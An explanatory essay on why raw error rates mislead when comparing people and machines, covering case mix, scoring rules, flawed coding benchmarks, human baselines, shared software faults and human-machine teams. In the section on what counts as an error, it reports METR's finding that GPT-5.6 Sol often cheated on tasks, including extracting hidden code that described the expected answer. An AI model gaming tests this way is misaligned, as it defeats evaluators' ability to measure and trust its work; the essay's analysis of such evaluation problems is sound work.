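A machine can have a much lower error rate than a person and still be worse at every kind of case. Suppose a hospital gives its robot mostly easy cases and its surgeon mostly hard ones:

| Cases | Robot's errors | Surgeon's errors |
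|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Hard | 12 of 100 (12%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 81 of 1,000 (8.1%) |

The surgeon's overall error rate is almost four times the robot's, although her rate is lower on both easy and hard cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Applying each one's rates to the same mix of cases gives a fairer comparison. If half the cases were easy and half hard, the robot would err in 6.5% of them and the surgeon in 5.25%.

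If these were real results, they would show that the robot's much lower overall error rate is no evidence that it is better. They would not prove that the surgeon is better either, because she made only one error in the easy cases, and the gap between 10% and 12% in the hard ones could easily be due to chance.

Sometimes the machine is better at one kind of case and the person at another. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, compared 134 people with a simple image classifier. Both saw five examples each of five types of nonsense object, and one example of a sixth type. They then had to say which type each new object belonged to. When the types looked alike, their error rates were:

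| Type of object | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier examples | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| One earlier example | 63.3% | 29.6% |

Based on these figures, the classifier would make fewer errors overall than people if less than about 19% of the objects were of the new type, and more if the share were higher. Cowley and colleagues attribute the classifier's weakness to the way it handled unequal numbers of examples, so a classifier that handled them better might not have it.

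### What counts as an error

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the case mix can. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model fails half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

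| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind another, Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, so even the ranking depends on the scoring rule.

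An ordinary error rate can change in the same way. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, fails 20 without cheating, and cheats on 30. Its error rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 29% if the researchers discard the tasks it cheated on, and 20% if cheating counts as success.

Someone who needs a working program should count cheating as failure. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding attempts that involved cheating can change the mix of tasks. In METR's test, it left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

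### When the scoring itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real open-source software, with automated tests that decide whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

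In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a program that did the same job under another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining 19.1%. However, models had seen some of the answers in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The score alone can't show whether flawed tests lowered it more than memorised answers raised it.

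The page *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, also rates the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete solutions pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if only 70% are sound, those models must have passed some of the broken ones.

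### Errors that people correct

An error rate can also mislead if it leaves out how often people or machines recover from their errors. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, imagine a person who fails at a task 5% of the time and fails to recover in 5% of those cases, so the task ends in failure only 0.25% of the time. A robot that failed 2% of the time and never recovered would have a lower error rate but eight times as many lasting failures.

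The 0.25% figure holds only if recovering is as easy as doing the task right the first time. If poor visibility caused the first error, it may also prevent the recovery. If half the recoveries failed, the person would still fail 2.5% of the time, and the robot would be slightly better.

### Which people to compare the machine with

The 20 airline pilots in Landman's stall experiment got 43% of the procedure wrong when they expected the stall and 75% when they did not. A machine that got 60% wrong would be worse than these pilots when they expected the stall and better than them when they did not.

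Like Waymo's benchmark, the human death rate includes impaired drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If drivers who had been drinking accounted for 41% of deaths but very few of the miles, excluding them would lower the human death rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would then need about 466 million miles without a death to show that they match it, instead of 275 million. The lower rate is the right benchmark for a sober driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi, but a city that wants fewer deaths may reasonably use the overall rate.

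Researchers compare machines with different groups of people, depending on their purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that including babies and people with cognitive decline would make "human level" easier for a machine to reach.

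Some baselines are harder to beat than any one person. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. If each of two experts failed 20% of the time, independently of the other, the better of their attempts would fail 4% of the time. A machine that failed 10% of the time would do better than either expert but worse than this baseline.

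*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". Testing people can correct that idea. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes experts predicting which of two versions of a product had done better in trials with real customers. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and were no more accurate when they felt confident.

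The number of people tested matters too. Cowley and colleagues criticise a well-known claim that a classifier had beaten people at recognising images, because the researchers had tested only one person. SRT-H's comparison also involved only one surgeon. Suppose surgeons' error rates typically differ from the overall average by about three percentage points. One surgeon's rate could then easily be six points above or below that average, however many operations we watched. The mean rate of nine surgeons would usually be within about two points of it.

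### Equal conditions

Researchers designing a fair test also have to decide which differences between people and machines to remove. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a person or machine knows (competence) from what it does in a test (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they know more about gravity than they show when they drop their toys.

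Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- **Limit machines like people.** Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina, they had to make larger changes to fool the classifiers. People who saw the altered images briefly also mistook the cat for a dog.
- **Limit people like machines.** Some classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, partly because they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.
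- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from part of a picture until the part gets too small, when their accuracy drops sharply. Machines seemed to decline gradually, but they showed a similar sharp drop when researchers selected the parts that suited them.

Some differences remain after these adjustments. In tests, nine image-recognition networks were close to chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find easy.

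Firestone wants to find out how similar human and machine vision are, but a hospital needs to know whether a robot or a surgeon will injure fewer patients. If the robot will have a poor view in every operation, the hospital should test it with that view.

### One fault in a thousand machines

Two groups can have the same average error rate but pose very different risks. Suppose 1,000 surgeons each have a 1% chance of making a certain error today, independently of one another. Together they will make ten errors on average, and almost always between two and 20.

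Now suppose 1,000 robots run the same software, and today's update has a 1% chance of containing a defect that makes all of them err. There is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected number of errors is still ten, but hospitals could probably cope with ten injured patients much more easily than with 1,000 on the same day.

A shared fault can also make a safety record look much stronger than it is. If the robots receive 50 such updates and perform one operation each after every update, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50,000 operations goes wrong. Treating the operations as independent would then give an upper bound of 0.006% on the error rate, when the true rate is 1%. But the record contains only 50 independent tests, one for each update, and 50 successes give an upper bound of 5.8%.

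Even a weak connection between errors matters. If n operators have the same error rate and the correlation between any two of them is r, the variance of the total number of errors is larger than it would be for independent operators by a factor of:

1 + (n − 1) × r

With 1,000 operators and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 11. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies, rises from 3.1 errors to 10.4. The 1,000 operators provide only as much information about the error rate as 91 independent ones would. The same formula applies to surgeons who all learned the same bad procedure.

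### A person and a machine together

A machine that makes more errors than a person can still be useful for checking the person's work. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. He criticises a study that judged AI models unsafe because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards on their own.

Suppose a laboratory worker misses 20% of hazards and a machine misses 40%. If their errors are independent, both will miss 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4), so adding the machine more than halves the number missed. Radpour gives the same figure, and acknowledges that the benefit depends on how often the worker and the machine miss the same hazards.

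If the person misses a share a, the machine misses a share b, and the correlation between their errors is r, the share that both miss is:

ab + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

For this worker and machine, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Share both miss | Extra hazards the machine catches, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 120 |
| 0.5 | About 18% | 22 |
| 0.61 (the highest possible here) | 20% | 0 |

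Radpour expects the errors to be largely independent because machines don't get tired or stop paying attention. That is plausible for hazards the worker overlooks when tired, but some hazards are hard for both to see. Suppose half of the hazards are easy, and the worker misses 5% of those while the machine misses 10%. The other half are hard, and the worker misses 35% of those while the machine misses 70%. Their average rates are still 20% and 40%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, 12.5% of all hazards will get past both of them, instead of the 8% expected if their errors were independent overall.

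The worker may also become less careful because she relies on the machine. If she starts to miss 45% of hazards, she and the machine together will miss 18%, even if their errors are independent. If she misses 50%, they will do no better together than she used to do alone.

When hazards are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 situations are hazardous, and a machine catches six of them but also raises an alarm in 10% of the safe ones. Of its 105 alarms, 99 will be false. Radpour considers false alarms a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, but Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that too many can lead people to ignore a system's reports.

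A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make a machine the better assistant. Suppose a worker misses 20% of hazards. Machine A misses 30%, including every one that she misses, so it can't help her catch more. Machine B misses 40%, but its misses are independent of hers, so together they miss 8%.

Adding more people can fail to help for similar reasons. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a majority vote of 15 experts was right in only 24 of 50 cases. The paper attributes this to a shared error, but independent guesses would give much the same result, because voting helps only if each voter does better than chance. If each expert had independently been right 60% of the time, the majority would have been right about 79% of the time.

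### What a comparison should report

Researchers often leave out details that readers need to judge a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state the number of people in the human baseline, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with that standard. Many of the recommended details were included inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers how researchers define a correct answer, why they trust it, and whether a system could cheat.

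For people and machines doing the same skilled task, a report should include at least:

- the number of errors and opportunities on each side, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated tests on the same patient, surgeon or software version
- separate error rates for easy and hard cases, and a list of the cases that the researchers excluded
- the definition of an error, who applied it, and how they scored corrected errors and cheating
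- who the people were, how rested they were, and what information or equipment only one side had
- which cases each side got wrong, so that readers can work out how the two would perform together
- how much harm the errors caused

Errors differ in severity, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean less harm. Suppose surgeons make 20 errors per 1,000 operations, and one in 100 of these errors injures a patient. Suppose also that a robot makes five errors per 1,000 operations, and one in ten injures a patient. The robot makes a quarter as many errors but injures two and a half times as many patients.

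### Which decisions an average can settle

An average error rate can be enough to choose between a person and a machine if their errors are equally harmful and the one chosen will handle the same mix of cases as in the comparison. For example, an insurer that will cover taxis on the same streets next year mainly needs to know the average cost of claims per mile. But it should also ask about faults shared by many taxis, since it might have to pay for 1,000 crashes at once.

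Average error rates can't show how to divide work between people and machines. If half of the hard objects in the experiment by Cowley and colleagues were of the new type, the classifier would get about 42% wrong and people about 29%, so people would do better on average. But giving the familiar objects to the classifier and the new ones to people would reduce the error rate to 25%, if someone could tell the two types apart beforehand.

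A machine's current error rate is also not enough to determine the best time to introduce it. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that accepting a small risk in the short term may bring larger gains later. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city, and driverless cars would cause 110 a year for two years, then learn enough from the experience to cause only 50 a year. Introducing the cars now would lead to 620 deaths over ten years, compared with 750 if the city waited five years for developers to reach the same standard through testing.

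The result depends on how much the cars learn from those first two years. If they never improved, introducing them immediately would lead to 1,100 deaths over the ten years, compared with 1,000 if people kept driving.
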